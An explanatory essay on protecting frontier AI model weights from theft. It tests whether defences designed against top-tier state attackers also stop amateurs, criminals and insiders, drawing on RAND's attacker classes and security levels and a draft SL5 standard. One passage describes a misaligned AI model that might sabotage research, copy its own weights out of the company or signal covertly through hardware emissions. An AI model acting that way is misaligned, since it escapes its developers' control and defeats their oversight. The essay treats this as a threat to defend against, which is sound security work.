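# Do defences built against the most capable states also stop weaker attackers? The case of AI model weights

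## Model weights, attackers and the five security levels

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. They determine what the model can do, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the restrictions its developer set. Theft matters most for frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time. Possible thieves include hobbyist hackers, criminal gangs, employees with a grudge, and the intelligence services of powerful states.

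Plans for protecting weights often rank all of these attackers on a single scale, from weakest to strongest, and match each step with a level of defence. The scale encourages the coverage assumption, which is the belief that a defence good enough for the strongest attackers must also stop everyone below them. A lot of money depends on this assumption. It lets a developer plan for the intelligence services and treat the hobbyists, gangs and employees as dealt with, but if it is wrong, the developer could pay for the most expensive defences available and still lose its weights to someone with a stolen password.

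### What a stolen copy is worth

Thiergart (2025) explained in the talk *Security* that weights are very large tables of numbers stored mostly in data centres, and that some researchers still kept copies on their own laptops.

Producing a model's weights costs far more than using them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the source of the field's current vocabulary, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, or how its parts fit together, but RAND thought the structure of the weights might reveal it.

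A developer whose weights are stolen loses more than money. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, many of a deployed model's safeguards are in the weights themselves, so a thief can remove them and distribute an unrestricted version at scale. The developer cannot recall the stolen copy. By RAND's count, such a theft had already happened once, or twice on a looser reading, to a model that was then among the best in the world. The press reports RAND cited concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

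Strong states have a further motive. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) argue in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for the highest level of protection, that once a laboratory is close to automating its own AI research, a frontier model is more valuable for doing research inside the company than for serving customers, and a rival state has strong reasons to take the model or keep others from having it.

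### Why weights are easier to guard than ideas

Frontier weights fill terabytes of storage, and RAND expected them to grow substantially. A file of that size is hard to move quietly. Suppose a developer caps the connection out of the weight store at one megabyte per second: a single terabyte then needs more than eleven days to get out. Such a cap is an outbound transfer limit. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a checking scheme with the same aim, which is to stretch a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years. ("Exfiltration" is the security term for smuggling data out.)

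Most people who work with a model never need unrestricted access to its weights, so a developer can also protect the weights by keeping them on a few machines and letting staff reach them only through software that makes copying difficult.

Transfer limits can't stop ideas from leaking. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture and leave with it, and many more employees need to know the architecture than need access to the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's 2024 work to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. Participants in its workshop said that some of the most valuable insights could escape through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Thiergart made the same point about secrets that are only a couple of lines of code long. But a stolen idea is of little use to someone without the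 computers, data and engineers to apply it, whereas a stolen weight file works straight away.

Size is only a limited defence, though. Paying customers expect a commercial model to be online at all times, so its developer cannot simply unplug the machines that hold it. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about limits on output, which some thought extremely useful and compatible with normal work, and others thought ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

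### How RAND scored the routes to the weights

RAND, a nonprofit research organisation in the United States, interviewed 32 people for the 2024 study. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. The others were government security personnel, security specialists from industry, independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organisations, and two specialists in insider threats. An insider is someone with legitimate access, such as an employee, contractor or partner, who misuses that access or leaks information through it.

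RAND compiled 38 attack vectors in nine categories from the interviews and the literature. An attack vector is a way for an attacker to get closer to the weights. RAND included a vector if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world, if most of the experts who commented on it considered it new but likely, or if several experts reported cases that had never become public.

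The experts then estimated how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5, on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, 3 means 40 to 60, 4 means 60 to 80, and 5 means above 80. One example from each category illustrates the results.

| Category (number of vectors) | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
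| Running unauthorised code (4) | Using a software flaw for which a fix exists | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising existing credentials (4) | Social engineering: tricking people into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system (4) | Flaws in that system's own code | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Finding an extra, less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
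| AI-specific (5) | Distillation: training an imitation on the model's outputs | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | Reaching an air-gapped network, one with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Unauthorised physical access (7) | Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Supply chain (3) | Services and equipment the organisation uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

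A supply-chain attack reaches its target through a supplier, a vendor or software that the target trusts. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed. RAND's scores for access to zero-days in quantity rise steeply, from 1 for OC1 and OC2 to 2 for OC3, 4 for OC4 and 5 for OC5.

The scores are easy to over-interpret. They assume that the victim is an average technology company with only the defences everyone has, unless the route involves beating a particular defence. A "success" means that the attacker got closer to the weights, which is well short of stealing them. Each score also describes a single operation by the most capable kind of attacker in its class, so repeated attempts raise the odds. The scores are only a rough centre of opinion, since most experts commented on a minority of the routes. The experts agreed much more about the three weaker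 classes than about the two strongest, so the scores for the strongest attackers, where the argument about coverage starts, are the least reliable.

If we count a route as open to an attacker when its score is above 1, then 10 of the table's 38 routes are open to OC1, 15 to OC2, 29 to OC3, 37 to OC4 and all 38 to OC5. Scores never fall as the attacker gets stronger, so every route open to one class is also open to all stronger ones. RAND counted eight routes that only the two strongest classes could realistically use, but its table shows nine. The extra one is probably military takeover, for which only OC5 has a score above 1. By either count, roughly three quarters of the routes a state might use are also open to much weaker attackers.

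### Five operational capacities

RAND defined the five classes by the resources available to an operation and called them operational capacities (OC). Each definition covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" a specified team. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions unchanged in 2026.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and prior access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
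| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own attack infrastructure; no access to the target |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; no access to the target, except for insiders |
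| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people across several professions, including spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top such institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades, plus the same state resources |

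The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2, then a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. RAND described the classes as thresholds along a continuum. The names in the first column are only illustrations, so where a name and a definition disagree, the definition takes precedence.

The classes sort operations, so the same attacker can appear in more than one. When a skilled hacker group attacks targets at random, the operation falls in OC1 or OC2. The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most. In this debate, "top-tier adversary" means a state institution running an OC5 operation.

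### Five security levels

Each class of attacker has a security level with the same number. The levels describe a result:

- SL1: the system can likely stop amateurs (OC1).
- SL2: it can likely stop most professional attackers who are being opportunistic, meaning that they make a moderate effort or have no particular target (OC2).
- SL3: it can likely stop crime syndicates or insiders (OC3).
- SL4: it can likely stop most of the standard operations of leading state institutions (OC4).
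- SL5: one could plausibly claim that it stops most of the top-priority operations of the most capable ones (OC5).

The wording is more cautious at the highest levels. SL4 "can likely" stop the attacks it is designed for, while SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" stop most of the operations it is designed for.

RAND also drew up a benchmark for each level, a list of concrete measures that it estimated to be the minimum. SL1 includes measures such as multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), access logs and fairly regular software updates. SL2 extends good practice to the whole organisation and moves the weights off personal devices and onto servers. SL3 reduces the number of people who can reach the weights and adds a programme against insiders. At SL4 the organisation stops trusting software at the critical points and enforces output limits in hardware.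 SL5 puts all weights not in production use on a completely isolated network and adds protection equivalent to that for top-secret government information. The benchmarks also require defence in depth, meaning extra layers in case one fails, with two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

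RAND listed each measure against a given route at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that route. Defences against bribery therefore first become necessary at SL3, where the score rises from 1 to 4. RAND then adjusted the lists using expert judgement. The experts again agreed about the lowest levels but not the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every existing attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

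The vocabulary spread anyway, and RAND's own engineers and other groups now design to it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a "Security Level 5" facility for running models, and *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* sorts the attackers in its model of cyber risk from OC1 to OC5. Thiergart and colleagues take their name for the highest level and their description of the enemy from RAND.

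### Three senses of "cover"

The coverage assumption appears in two parts of the framework. One is the description of attackers. RAND called its classes of attacker monotonic: "By definition, each category includes the capacities of all preceding ones." RAND acknowledged that a single scale is a simplification, since real attackers differ in funding, skill, numbers, infrastructure and the access they already have. It accepted the simplification because companies and governments needed some way to tie rising AI capabilities to rising security requirements. Readers facing attackers who did not fit the classes were told to adapt their defences.

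The security measures are cumulative. To meet the SL2 benchmark, an organisation must first have implemented everything in SL1. SL3 requires everything in SL1 and SL2, and so on up to SL5. The 2026 extension to algorithmic insights follows the same pattern.

These two features support different claims. People who say that top-tier defences "cover" weaker attackers may mean either claim, or something else.

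Cover *by definition* is a deduction: an SL5 system stops OC5 operations, an OC5 operation can do whatever a lesser one can, so an SL5 system stops the lesser ones too. Apart from the word "most", the logic is fine. But the claim is about results, and no incident can refute it. If an amateur gets into a supposedly SL5 system with a leaked password, it follows that the system was never SL5. A developer learns nothing from this about what to build. The deduction also requires that real OC5 attackers can do whatever lesser attackers can. RAND's definitions make this true of capacities on paper, but RAND also put insiders in OC3 because of access that a better-funded outsider may not have.

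Cover *by construction* is a claim about what a list contains. The SL5 benchmark requires everything in the four below it, so anyone who has fully implemented SL5 has also implemented those, and an auditor can check this. The protection against weak attackers then comes largely from the lower lists. For example, SL2 requires a hardware security key for sensitive access, which protects against a stolen password and would work just as well in a company that never got beyond SL2. It remains uncertain whether the lists are good enough, and RAND said that they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

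Nothing in RAND's framework supports cover *by implication*, the stronger claim that the measures aimed at states are enough by themselves. RAND warned that strong security against one category of attack does not protect an organisation from the others, and generally advised organisations to bring one security level to maturity before paying for the next.

A hypothetical company keeps its weights on an isolated network in a shielded room, strictly limits data transfers, and vets everyone who enters. It has not given its staff hardware keys or reviewed its vendors' security, both of which RAND asks for at SL2. If each level is a cumulative list of required measures, the company is not at SL5, or even at SL2. If a level is defined by the attackers it can stop, whether the company is at SL5 depends on whether a top-priority state operation would fail against it. If defences built against the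 most capable states are assumed to stop everyone else too, the company is already safe from all attackers.

Readers can easily confuse one sense with another, and published documents can add to the confusion. For example, the draft from Thiergart and colleagues mainly lists what is new or different at SL5 compared with existing high-security standards, and gives priority to whatever takes years to prepare. The list includes the isolated network, the shielded buildings and the physical limit on outgoing data. According to the introduction, most controls from the existing standards are also necessary, and later versions are to map them, but somebody who read only the list could come away believing in cover by implication.

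*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage explaining that Google DeepMind's security levels follow RAND's goals and principles but not its concrete measures. This is a reasonable choice for a company that wants freedom in how it reaches a goal. But without RAND's cumulative lists of measures, a higher level no longer automatically includes the protections of the levels below it. The company has since found one of RAND's steps too coarse, and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduced a "Security Level 2+". According to the article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this level adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2.

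Cover by construction is hardly disputed, because anyone can open the benchmarks and see that each level includes the ones below it. Most of the dispute is over cover by implication, or how well the defences built for states would stop weaker attackers if the ordinary defences were missing or had decayed. The rest is over whether cover by definition describes real attackers, since some weaker ones may have advantages, such as a staff pass or thousands of tries, that a single scale leaves out.

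## The case that top-tier defences cover weaker attackers

The best case for the coverage assumption combines a logical argument about which routes are open to which attackers with an engineering argument about controls that work the same way whoever is attacking.

### The inclusion argument

Suppose every route open to a weaker attacker, such as an amateur, is also open to a stronger one, such as a top-priority state operation. Then a defence that closes all of the stronger attacker's routes also closes all of the weaker attacker's.

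The argument needs two premises. The first, nested routes, is that every route open to a weaker attacker is also open to the most capable states (A lies within S). The second, complete closure, is that the defences close every route open to those states (S lies within C). This argument improves on cover by definition because a developer can check both premises against a list of actual routes and see whether either is false.

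RAND's scores never fall as attackers get stronger, which supports the idea that attack routes are nested, with stronger attackers able to use every route open to weaker ones. States also have good reason to use simple methods, such as a stolen password, when those are enough to get in. RAND pointed out that using a valuable software flaw risks exposing it and spoiling it for later operations. Operation Aurora, a campaign that took trade secrets from Google and other large American companies, relied on targeted phishing, or deceptive messages sent to chosen people.

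Planning for states therefore forces a developer to deal with ordinary attacks. Of the 38 routes in RAND's table, 10 are open to amateurs and 29 to criminal syndicates, and a team that wants to close all 38 has to close those too. The SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit behind the draft standard for the highest level, also defines its goal broadly. Its web page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, describes SL5 as cyber, physical, insider and supply-chain security together. By that description, a site with excellent network isolation but careless suppliers has not reached SL5.

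Closing every route is much harder. RAND noted that different kinds of route often lead to the weights independently, so one forgotten and poorly protected copy can undo an otherwise thorough defence. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a defence stops attempts on each of the 38 routes 99 times out of 100, and the routes fail independently. A state that tries each route once has about a 32 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁸) of getting through on at least one. An amateur with ten routes has at most about a 10 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

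So the argument still holds when some routes are not fully closed, but it then shows only that the weaker attacker is no more likely than the stronger one to succeed in any single operation. Their chances may be equal. If a developer closes 37 routes perfectly but forgets to fix a well-known software flaw, both the amateur and the state can use it.

Supporters can reply that a good design doesn't try to guard 38 doors equally well. It gets rid of as many doors as possible.

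### Controls that do not depend on who attacks

RAND's 2024 advice already leaned towards this view. From SL3 upwards, RAND told defenders to assume that attackers have access or abilities nobody expected. An attacker might be an employee, have a zero-day, or have studied the system for longer than its developers did. RAND quoted the security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". The attack surface is everything an attacker can reach and interact with, and a defender can shrink it without having to guess who will find the next flaw.

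In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), Steve Comer of RAND and the consultant William Young applied similar reasoning to an AI data centre that had to withstand a state. They started from the losses the operator must prevent and treated the list of threats as a tactical matter. They cut every step and feature the facility could do without. Their design had fixed software, no networking, few people on site and tight restrictions on what could physically come in. They think adding controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside".

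The SL5 Task Force's draft standard, version 0.1 of March 2026, describes the approach in more detail. The Task Force wants AI developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its technical track has about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier laboratories. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as an overlay, a set of additions and settings for the catalogue of security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The engineering argument depends mostly on five of the draft's technical controls, together with the outbound transfer limit.

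Staff train, study and run the protected models on an isolated network with no connection to any outside network. An attacker who tricks an employee into revealing a password therefore cannot use it over the internet. The isolated network can span several sites, including an office in another city, but traffic between sites must pass through two successive encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product is not enough to expose it. Data from outside, such as training text, stays in a physically separate staging area until it passes screening.

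Within that network, smaller isolated areas called weight enclaves contain the weights and the systems that need to read them directly to train, fine-tune, run or examine the inner workings of the model. Each enclave occupies a single building, and the draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Other work, including experiments that AI models write and run themselves, happens outside the enclaves. This keeps a great deal of experimental code, much of it never fully reviewed by a human, away from the weights.

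An enclave's machines run only programs that staff have tested and cryptographically signed before installation. The signature lets a machine check who approved a program and whether anyone has changed it since. Nobody can open an interactive coding session inside an enclave. The AI chips also check signatures, down to the small programs that make up a single computation. Malicious software without a valid signature fails the check whether a teenager or an intelligence service wrote it. An attacker's skill still matters if the approved code contains a flaw, so the draft also calls for keeping the amount of approved software to a minimum.

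Sensitive operations on the weights, or on the keys that protect them, need authorisation from two people, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. The developer can enforce this rule cryptographically by splitting a secret so that neither person holds all of it. A single stolen identity, bribe or angry employee is then not enough to authorise an operation. Two people who collude can still defeat the rule, so NIST's catalogue suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder.

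The last of the five protects the weights if an attacker takes over the AI chip's host computer. The weights arrive at the chip encrypted. Before decrypting them, the chip cuts off the host's access to the relevant memory, and it re-encrypts the data before restoring access. Even someone with full administrator rights on the host should therefore see only encrypted data. The chip can also prove to other machines what it is and which software it is running, a procedure called attestation.

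This technique is called confidential computing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explained in a joint white paper how it could protect a running model. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, notes that RAND strongly recommended the technique for SL4 and SL5 once it was available. RAND's experts disagreed about much else at those levels but overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next strategic step, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024.

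### Eighteen and a half days

The outbound transfer limit is the clearest example of a control that applies equally to all attackers. In the draft, hardware at the edge of the enclave enforces the limit. Thiergart and colleagues describe it as a "hard cap" on the risk of theft that holds even if an attacker gets past the other mechanisms undetected.

Take a model with 2 terabytes of weights behind a limit of 10 megabits per second. Both numbers are illustrative.

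- 2 terabytes is 2 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits.
- At 10⁷ bits per second, sending them takes 1.6 × 10⁶ seconds.
- 1.6 × 10⁶ seconds is about 18.5 days.

The transfer would take the same time for an amateur, an engineer about to resign, or an intelligence service with a billion dollars to spend. That time is also the best case for the thief, because the theft would have to use the entire connection. This would block all legitimate traffic for two and a half weeks, and somebody would probably notice. With a tenth of the capacity, the transfer would take 185 days.

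Attackers do differ in how well they can use the time. According to RAND, most intrusions by the most advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. A designer therefore has to set the limit for the most patient attacker, and a limit strict enough for a state leaves a wide margin against someone whom the security team would catch within a week. The inclusion argument works very well here because the stronger attacker's advantage is patience, which is exactly what a stricter limit counters.

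The calculation depends on the weights being much larger than anything that legitimately has to leave the enclave. The draft states this assumption and says that developers need other controls if it fails. It also suggests ways to keep legitimate traffic small, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they cross the boundary. The limit applies only to the network connection. Transfers too large for it have to travel on encrypted physical media, which are protected by the encryption, physical safeguards and the people who handle the media.

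The draft includes other measures specifically because of states. Weight enclaves need shielded racks that weaken electromagnetic emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, over a wide range of frequencies. The stated reason is that states can extract sensitive information from those emissions. This shielding adds very little against a thief with a stolen password, so the engineering argument applies to only part of what a developer would pay for.

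### Help against other kinds of threat

Supporters can also argue that defences against states help against attackers that differ in kind as well as in strength. A misaligned AI model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might sabotage research or try to copy its own weights out of the company. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues treat this as a distinct form of insider threat and claim that the defences against it "substantially overlap" with those against states.

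A model that tries to send out its own weights faces the same transfer limit as a human thief, and it cannot run unsigned code in the enclave. The draft also gives shielding a second purpose, since an advanced model might be able to communicate covertly by varying its hardware's emissions.

But the draft only asserts the overlap, and it leaves measures specific to misaligned AI to later versions. Its building rules also suggest that the overlap has limits. They draw on the US government's standard for rooms that hold highly classified information. A developer worried only about the theft of weights and keys needs different parts of that standard from one that also worries about sabotage or AI systems acting on their own.

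RAND made the better-supported point that reducing the risk from employees also reduces the risk from outsiders who pose as employees or take over their devices. An outsider who controls an engineer's laptop can do roughly what the engineer can. If the engineer can reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, the outsider faces the same obstacle. Giving fewer people access also leaves outsiders with fewer people to impersonate.

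This argument relies on blocking a step that two different attacks share, so it doesn't depend on a ranking of attackers. It is more useful to a developer than the general claim that strong defences stop weak attackers, because the developer can ask which step a proposed control blocks and which other attackers need that step.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

In August 2026 RAND published a design for a secure inference data centre, a site built specifically to run models that have already been trained. The design goes much further in removing routes, and RAND intends the facility to meet SL5.

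The design strictly separates the system into parts and uses data diodes, hardware devices that let data pass in only one direction. Formal verification proves mathematically that the protocols for communication between the parts behave as specified. RAND applies the same methods to the most important components, and the whole system has as few features as possible.

A diode reduces the transfer limit to zero in the blocked direction, so an attacker cannot get data out that way by waiting longer. *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) makes a similar formal argument for a smaller device, a terminal that runs its own model and receives data over a one-way channel with no return path to any outside network. Srinivasan and Vasu have filed a provisional patent application on parts of the design, so they have an interest in the conclusion. A data centre that answers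 questions is harder to protect because it must keep at least one outward path open for the answers. How much of the advantage remains depends on how good the controls on that path are.

RAND says that operators could build these facilities today with proven technologies, though two years earlier it wrote that SL5 was not yet possible. Much of the difference probably comes from how little the new facilities have to do. They have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND acknowledges that these constraints make them unsuitable for general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

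RAND's design supports the assumption that top-tier defences also stop weaker attackers, for this type of facility. An opportunist who scans the internet for weak machines will not find one there, and a criminal gang has few employees to approach. But a company that serves a model to millions of paying customers has to keep many of the connections and features that the design removes.

### What supporters concede

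An isolated network protects only the copies of the weights inside it. RAND's SL5 benchmark exempted weights in production use from complete network isolation, and RAND called for more research into running production models at that level. The draft standard's isolated network has no publicly accessible parts and serves models only for the developer's internal use. If the developer also sells access to the same model, it needs another copy outside that network, and the isolation does not protect that copy.

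Some of the necessary hardware does not exist yet. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the host's processor, whereas the draft calls for the AI chip to control it. Commercial chip makers also do not design against physical attacks, and current products cannot stop someone from combining individually approved operations into a leak. The draft leaves open whether suitable chips will be available in time.

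The draft also sets no figure for the transfer limit. It leaves open whether encrypted links between distant sites can be secure against states at all, and states that the best available screening of incoming data is insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. A company's own chief security officer or site security manager can certify that a building meets the rules, and it is unresolved whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance. This matters because the inclusion argument relies on closure being complete, and that premise gives the argument little support if nobody independent has checked it.

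The SL5 Task Force, which supports this view, writes that current best practice falls short of SL5. It expects that, on the present path, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches that level.

The draft's most important feature for coverage is that it lists only additions to existing security baselines. The finished version is to build on Impact Level 6, a US Defense Department standard for classified information in the cloud. Supporters therefore rely on other standards for the ordinary protections. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights offers them some reassurance, since it describes the measures at the lower levels as close to industry best practice and adds that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" them. But that is weak support, because the whole argument assumes that these protections are in place.

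The older baselines may also fit AI facilities badly. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) treats data centres for frontier training as a distinct class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value in one place. Work on the middle of the scale is also continuing. NIST's agenda (2026) for a workshop on AI data centres lists Thiergart's talk on the SL5 overlay next to one on SL3 by RAND's Jair Aguirre.

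The draft leaves a lot to the baselines. Its section on identification and authentication, for example, has a single entry, which covers how AI chips prove their identity to each other and to other machines. A developer has to look to the baselines for the rules on how employees log in to their computers.

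## The case that different attackers need different defences

The inclusion argument works only if attackers can be ranked so that the strongest can do everything the others can. Critics of the coverage assumption doubt that real attackers can be ranked this way. An intelligence service has far more money and skill than one of a company's engineers, but the engineer already has a staff pass. A criminal gang may be worse than the intelligence service at breaking into any particular company, but that may not matter to the gang because it is trying thousands of them. A defence designed against the intelligence service could therefore work well against it but do very little to stop the engineer or the gang.

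### Several scales instead of one

Security researchers were describing attackers in this way long before frontier AI. In *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology*, Salter, Saydjari and colleagues (1998) characterised adversaries by their resources, access and tolerance of risk, and argued that a defender needs countermeasures only for attacks that fit the adversary's resources and objectives. Bruce Schneier, a co-author, wrote in *Attack Trees* (1999) that "security" has no meaning without an answer to questions such as "Secure from whom?" Organised criminals, for example, will pay for expensive attacks and risk prison, while bored graduate students usually won't try bribery or blackmail.

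Intel turned the idea into a catalogue. *Threat Agent Library Helps Identify Information Security Risks* (Casey, 2007) described 22 types of people who might harm the company's systems, using eight attributes that included access, resources, skill, willingness to break the law and the wish to stay hidden. Intel's *Understanding Cyberthreat Motivations to Improve Defense* (2015) added motivation as a ninth because it made a significant difference to planning. Some of the people in the catalogue, such as untrained employees, mean no harm, so they have no obvious place on a scale of attacking operations.

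Casey also warned of a "TV news effect", in which the attackers who get the most publicity seem the most dangerous, so organisations spend too much of their security budget on stopping them. An AI developer that reads mostly about foreign spies could make the same mistake.

When attackers are compared on several traits, one outranks another only if it is at least level on every trait and ahead on at least one. Mathematicians call this a partial order, because it can leave some pairs unranked. The table below ranks three attackers against each other on five traits, from 1 (lowest) to 3 (highest). The ranks are invented for illustration.

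| Trait | State team | Lone employee | Criminal group trying thousands of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Money | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Existing access | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Number of attempts | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Indifference to being caught | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The state team gets a 2 for access because attackers in RAND's top class may have built up access over decades. It also gets a 2 for indifference, since its officers seldom face arrest but discovery can ruin methods it wants to reuse. The employee risks losing their job and perhaps going to prison. The criminals lose little if one victim in thousands notices them.

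The state team beats the employee on four traits but loses on access. It beats the criminals on skill, money and access but loses on the other two. The criminals beat the employee on everything except access. So none of the three beats another on every trait. The ranks are open to dispute, since an employee who is about to leave the country may not fear arrest at all, but changing that entry would not alter this result. If access were left out of the comparison, however, the employee would rank below both of the others.

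Pairs of attackers that can't be ranked become more common as the number of traits grows. If five traits were independent, with no ties, the chance that one of two randomly chosen attackers led on all five would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16. Real traits are correlated, because attackers with more money can hire more skilled people. Casey's catalogue assumes that anyone working with a government's resources is an expert. The share of pairs that can be ranked is therefore probably well above 1 in 16, but there is no reason to expect that every pair can be.

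### A state can recruit an employee

Supporters of the coverage assumption have a good answer to the table, because a state that lacks a staff pass can bribe an employee who has one and do anything that employee can do. RAND gave its top class of attacker the maximum score for bribery.

A state that steals through an employee has to take more steps than an employee who acts alone. It has to find a suitable person, make contact and win them over, and a defence can work by catching any one of those extra steps. For example, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend strict rules on international travel and a duty to report relationships, to help protect algorithmic insights from the standard operations of leading state institutions. Such rules might well expose a state's attempt to recruit someone, but they would probably do nothing about an engineer who decides alone to take a copy, because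 there is no recruiter to find.

The same paper also recommends compulsory holidays and rotation of duties, so that irregularities come to light while the usual person is away. This could catch both an engineer acting alone and one recruited by a state, because it targets a step that the two attacks share. A developer who claims that a defence against states also covers insiders has to show that it blocks a shared step.

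Schneier's attack trees are a way to check this. A tree has the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath, each broken into steps. The defender marks each step with its cost, required equipment or risk, then looks for the best attack for a particular kind of attacker. In Schneier's invented example, the cheapest way to open a safe without special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the defender pays that person more, the bribe rises to $80,000 and the cheapest attack becomes one that costs $60,000, presumably hiring thugs to make threats. The pay rise makes the safe more secure against people without special equipment, but it makes no difference to a burglar who can cut the safe open.

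Schneier made a similar point about PGP, a program for encrypting email. Users worried about the length of their encryption keys, although recording what someone typed was much easier than breaking even a short key. He compared doubling the key length to "putting an enormous stake into the ground" and hoping the enemy would run into it, when a lower fence all the way round would have worked better.

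Formal work on attackers partly supports both sides. *Systematic Classification of Attackers via Bounded Model Checking* (Rothstein-Morris, Sun and Chattopadhyay, 2019) models an attacker as the set of components they control in a digital circuit, and computes which of the circuit's security requirements each attacker can break. An attacker who controls everything another controls, and more, can break at least as many requirements. The inclusion argument uses the same logic, which holds whenever one attacker's set contains the other's. It does not cover two attackers who each control something the other does not.

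Rothstein-Morris and colleagues also distinguish an attacker's capability (what they control) from their power (what they can break). Their small example circuit has three components open to attack and three requirements, one of which fails even without an attacker. Someone who controls only one particular logic gate can break all three requirements, as can someone who controls all three components. The researchers suggest that designers may want to deal first with attackers who control little but can do as much damage as the strongest. A disgruntled engineer with access to the weights fits this description fairly well.

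If attackers cannot be ranked in a single order, defences may not be either. Gupta and Rana (2026) studied this problem for encryption in *GAUGE*. Experts rate encryption schemes in "bits", and each extra bit doubles the resources needed for the best known attack. When only computing time is counted, the newer scheme ML-KEM-768 scores 186 bits and the older AES-192 scores 192. But attacking ML-KEM-768 also takes a lot of memory, and in their model the order reverses once memory is given more than about 4.5 percent of the weight of time. They prove that when a ranking reverses like this, no single rating can simultaneously reflect the true resources needed, compare every pair of schemes and stay the same however the attacker's resources are weighted.

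Gupta and Rana varied accounting rules, not kinds of people, so the result applies to AI developers only by analogy, but the analogy is still useful. A shielded building protects well against a state that can read electromagnetic emissions but does almost nothing against an employee who is about to resign. Promptly removing leavers' accounts helps much more against the employee than against the state, so a single security level cannot describe how much protection each measure gives against each attacker.

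### RAND's mixed third class

RAND's text supports much of this argument. Its OC3 class contains both crime syndicates and insiders, and its example of an insider is a senior member of the research team. Such an insider has far less money and expertise than a syndicate but much more access.

RAND grouped cybercrime syndicates and insider threats together as OC3 because defending robustly against either takes a comparable investment, although the specific measures overlap only partly. Its SL3 benchmark therefore combines the measures needed against every member of the class. By RAND's own account, then, two attackers in the same class can need different defences.

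Grouping the insider with the syndicate in OC3 also affects the feasibility scores. Each score describes the most capable member of a class, so the OC3 scores combine the strengths of both, even though there may be no real attacker who has them all. RAND also defined each class to include the capacities of those below it, so OC4 and OC5 include the insider's access even if a particular state team has no one inside. The steady rise in scores, which supporters cite as evidence that routes are nested, therefore results partly from RAND's definition.

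Insiders also don't fit neatly into the order of the levels. SL2's threat model excludes them, although RAND called them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A developer working up from SL1 will therefore be protected against professional hackers for some time before it is protected against its own staff.

RAND also said that a developer cannot make up for a weak defence in one area by strengthening another. Extra spending against unauthorised code, for instance, "does not compensate for gaps" in physical security or in protection against bribery and extortion.

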